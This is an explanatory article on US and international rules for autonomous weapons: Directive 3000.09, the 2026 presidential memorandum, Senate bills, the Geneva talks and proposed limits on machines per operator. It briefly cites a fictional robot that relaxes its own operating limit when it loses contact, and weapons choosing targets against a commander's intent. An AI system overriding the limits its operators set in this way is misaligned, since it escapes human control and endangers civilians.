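The directive does not apply to unarmed machines or mines, so it does not cover some of the machines that spend the longest without human contact. These include survey submarines and, if the Navy treats it as a mine, the torpedo-armed Hammerhead.

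### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A drone that locks on to a vehicle its operator picked |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
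| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it | The 50 drones hunting rocket launchers |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Their definition comes closest to a rule about operator contact, because it requires that the operator be able to step in before too much damage occurs. If that much damage could occur within ten seconds, a stop button that takes a minute to work would not be enough. But the definition covers only the ability to stop the weapon, which an operator could have while watching something else.

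Under the directive, a weapon that finds targets but needs an operator's permission to attack them is semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control of the decision. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. The officer with 84 drones and five seconds per request would therefore be operating a semi-autonomous weapon, even though in the model of hurried judgement that officer approved attacks on 83 per cent of the objects that were not launchers.

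An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The difference becomes unclear when the group moves. Just Security described a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether drones that search for them one by one are still attacking the group a person selected or are now choosing their own targets.

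The same drone can also fall into different categories depending on its settings. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide on each attack. Under the directive, a weapon can skip senior review as a semi-autonomous system only if it has no mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. A drone with an autonomous mode that operators have orders not to use would therefore still need the review. If the software has the capability but no official mode uses it, whether the drone needs review depends on how "intended" is interpreted.

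### When a weapon must stop or ask

The directive's limits on time and area are more specific than its clause on judgement. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose one of the 50 drones finds a launcher two minutes before the patrol ends, but the launcher drives out of the ten-kilometre square. The drone must break off or ask a human for permission to continue. If jamming has cut its link, it must break off. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a fictional ambulance robot relaxes its own limit when its message fails to get through. A weapon that did the same would violate this rule.

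The rule requires contact in only one situation, however long the weapon has been operating alone. It sets no maximum time or area. A commander could set limits of two days and a square 100 kilometres on each side, and drones that stayed within them would comply.

The directive is less clear about whether a drone must stop when a school bus arrives. It also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could make the absence of civilians one of them. If she does not, the bus's arrival does not breach any of the weapon's constraints. Officials who review a new autonomous weapon must check that its design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets", but the directive leaves the method to them.

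The glossary does not define "engagement" either. If the whole patrol is one engagement, the drones need further input only at the edge of the square or after two hours. If each launcher is a separate engagement, the limits could apply to each one. Lawyers disagree in the same way about where an attack begins and ends.

### Senior review and what happens in practice

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief joins them for the second.

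Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though not from the rest of the directive. They include semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal weapons, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The 50 drones would need both approvals, but the run in which one officer accepted or refused requests from twelve aircraft would need neither. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

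There is little public evidence of what officials have done to meet the directive's requirements. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review. After the revision, the Pentagon declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have approved many weapons, refused some or received no requests.

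In June 2026 a Pentagon official described the policy as stricter than it is, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. The official may have been describing practice rather than policy. Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but noted that the Pentagon had never directly denied it.

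### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also keeps a requirement for rigorous testing and calls for AI systems to be "controllable".

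Under the memorandum's definition, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action" when necessary. This is close to the engineers' definition of supervisory control. The memorandum does not specify whether the definition applies to every weapon throughout its flight or to a type of weapon over several months. A drone out of contact would fail the first requirement, but an army could meet the second by studying the results of past strikes and correcting the software. The new directive could adopt either reading.

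A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent the defence secretary six questions. Gallego (2026) asked:

1. how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire;
2. whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility that enemies would use such incidents to turn allies against American bases;
3. how it would balance speed against the risk that enemies would trick the weapons into hitting the wrong people;
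4. what would protect civilians in the countries that host American forces;
5. whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory;
6. which staff were working on civilian harm.

He wanted answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the week after he sent the letter that he had not yet received a reply. None of his questions concerned the number of machines per operator, though he warned against limiting people's ability to exercise judgement.

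The deadline for the rewrite was 3 September, but no report of a new directive had appeared by early December. By then the Pentagon was working on a larger reorganisation. On 30 November it set out a timetable for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department may have finished the directive without announcing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April, but the latest public version is from 2023.

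### The Senate's human-responsibility clause

Congress could put similar requirements into law, which a president cannot change by memorandum. On 4 June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require that people be able to understand the context in which a weapon operates, supervise it, intervene or end its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law.

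Kelly's bill requires supervision and the power to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". This is nearly circular, because engineers who build a drone with no radio can argue that supervision in flight is not appropriate to its design. The exception is sensible for a missile that flies for ten seconds, but the wording doesn't limit it to short flights. Like the directive, the bill sets no ratio of machines to supervisors and no contact interval.

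Its record-keeping rules could do more for human control. Weapons would have to keep data on how they selected targets and what their operators did. A central repository would collect reports of weapons that chose a target against the commander's intent, whether or not the attack went ahead. Investigators could use these records to count refusals, which wartime inquiries seldom cover, and to measure how long each approval took.

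The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence act in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft mostly follows another bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and combines "ultimate human responsibility" with the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Coons and Reed bill places weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail in level 1, and those that pose a moderate or high risk in level 2 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee's draft would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

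NOTUS pointed out that the draft does not describe what human judgement would involve. The draft would make the Pentagon's phrase legally binding but no more exact. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office in a year when the department proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, and MeriTalk reported that the House committee had passed its own version by 44 to 12. The House text has a section on the House Armed Services Committee's plans to update policy on autonomous systems. Both chambers still had to pass their bills and agree on a single text before it could go to the president.

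### Faster fielding or longer testing

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued for moving quickly in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They wrote that a typical strike with a small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, and that "software is the only way out". Russia was already using autonomous drones and learning from every attack. They argued that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because an army that waits falls behind one that gains experience.

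Their remedy, however, was to experiment in training and exercises, which is itself a kind of testing. They also wanted the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. This software can make the decision to strike, but the military usually applies the definition only to the drone.

The case for keeping the tests is based on the consequences of a weapon failing near friendly troops and civilians. Gallego argued that the United States could lose the use of an ally's bases or airspace after one bad incident, and that an enemy who knew this might try to cause one. The Patriot shootdowns support part of his argument. Army tests had revealed that the software misclassified aircraft, but crews never learned of it. The testing was necessary, but it was useless without a way to pass the results on to the crews.

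Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That is reasonable for weapons that miss their targets, but a force may still consider a weapon reliable if it consistently hits its targets and occasionally hits a farmer's truck.

The senior review has also probably delayed little. Nobody had gone through the whole process in the directive's first decade, defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review. The review may have discouraged some officials from proposing weapons at all, which the public record would not show. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts thought the 2023 version helped developers, since its flowchart showed them which steps to take. Cutting the review might therefore save little time, and although cutting the tests could save more, it would carry the risks Gallego described.

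### The United Nations expert group

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Since 2024 a group of government experts has been negotiating a draft text on autonomous weapons.

In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several wanted the draft to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. The draft's limits on targets and operation go back to the group's 2023 report, which said that states must, when necessary, restrict the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its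 operation. The limit on scale could in principle cap the number of machines, but the group gave no figure.

The American delegation rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Judgement and care describe how a person behaves, while control also requires power over the weapon. The commander of the 50 drones would show judgement and care if she studied the map for an hour, chose the quietest square and launched in good faith, even though she could not stop a drone that then turned towards a tractor.

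The United States opposed a fixed standard mainly because, it argued, the laws of war already demand human judgement where it matters, enemies would not observe the new limits, and commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. It also argued that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input than one that circles over a city. In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani cited the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza as a case where a flexible standard could not prevent oversight from becoming nominal. They suggested adding minimum review procedures and stricter control for the riskiest functions.

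### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

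The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia held that existing law was enough and objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold, who supports a treaty, described how the proposal shrank during the last night:

1. Delegates had begun with a plan to negotiate a "protocol", which would have been binding.
2. By about two in the morning the text referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
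3. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, defended this as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The group can still write detailed limits, but Russia or the United States can block any of them.

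The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. In addition to the limits in its 2022 statement, it wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and a ban on those that target people. The drones that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut would violate the second ban. The 50 drones hunting launchers might not if they aimed only at vehicles, but they would still have to meet the limits on area and time and work under effective supervision.

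Russia takes almost the opposite position. It argues that the laws of war already govern these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The first point has some merit. If someone deliberately sent a drone to kill civilians at a petrol station, that was a war crime even without a treaty on autonomy. But existing law has no specific rule that a weapon must stop after a set time, stay in contact or keep a record of why it chose a target, and the other states want to fill those gaps.

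### A rule with a number in it

American rules for small civilian drones do limit how many aircraft one person may fly. Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds, allows a person to pilot only one at a time without a waiver. Applicants for a waiver must show that the operation would be safe. Drone light show companies use these waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft with one pilot, on choreographed routes away from the crowd.

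| Text | Machines per person | Contact | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No limit | Operator input if the weapon cannot finish within its limits, unless it stops | The limits of an engagement, and the target or target group if the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| Kelly's bill | No limit | Supervision "when appropriate given system design" | Nothing specific |
| Red Cross position | No number, but a limit on scale | Effective supervision, with time to intervene | Types of target, area, duration and situation |
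| Civilian drone rule | One without a waiver | The pilot or an observer keeps the aircraft in sight | How to conduct the flight |

The civilian rule has a simpler purpose, which is to protect other aircraft and people on the ground from collisions. Any accident is a failure, no matter who is harmed. A weapons rule has to permit some destruction and prevent the rest. A cap on machines per person would not do this, because it does not regulate what the weapons attack or how well the person judges each target.

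Governments have other reasons to avoid numerical limits. An enemy would learn from a published limit how many targets it takes to overwhelm an operator. Forces could also argue about what to count, since a swarm of 50 under one order could count as 50 machines or one. Vague words are also easier to agree on, because delegates who want very different levels of control can all accept "appropriate".

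These are good arguments against one number for all weapons, but weaker ones against setting a number for each weapon. The civilian rule is a useful model because it sets a cautious limit and requires anyone seeking a waiver to provide evidence for exceeding it. The Pentagon could adapt its existing review process to work the same way. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers must confirm that tests have shown that people can exercise appropriate judgement with it. They could also ask each applicant for the largest number of machines per operator at which this was true, and keep the figure secret.

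A rule could also set a maximum risk and let the time between checks vary. If the limit were a 5 per cent chance that a civilian had entered the area since the last check, the longest allowed time between checks would range from about a minute in the patrol's square to 17 hours on the remote stretch of sea. That answers the American objection that one threshold cannot fit every setting. However, commanders would need a believable estimate of how often civilians arrive, which is hard to get in a war.

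A rule on target approval could set the share of mistakes that operators must catch. Testers would mix false targets into an exercise and count how many the operators refused. In a short test, operators who catch at least 90 per cent of errors in the long run still have a good chance of missing one, and worse operators may pass by luck. An officer who catches only 90 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance (0.9<sup>29</sup>) of catching 29 false targets in a row, so a perfect score on 29 would be fairly strong evidence that he does better than that. Equally strong evidence that he does better than 99 per cent would require a perfect score on 299. The testers would have to repeat the exercise with more drones until scores fell. They would also have to count valid targets wrongly refused, since an officer could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

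Such a test would be easier to write into national policy than into a treaty. Inspectors could perhaps learn from a captured drone what kinds of target it would attack, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia, but not how many other drones its operator was supervising or how long she had looked at the picture. A treaty that limited either would depend on records that only the state using the weapon holds.
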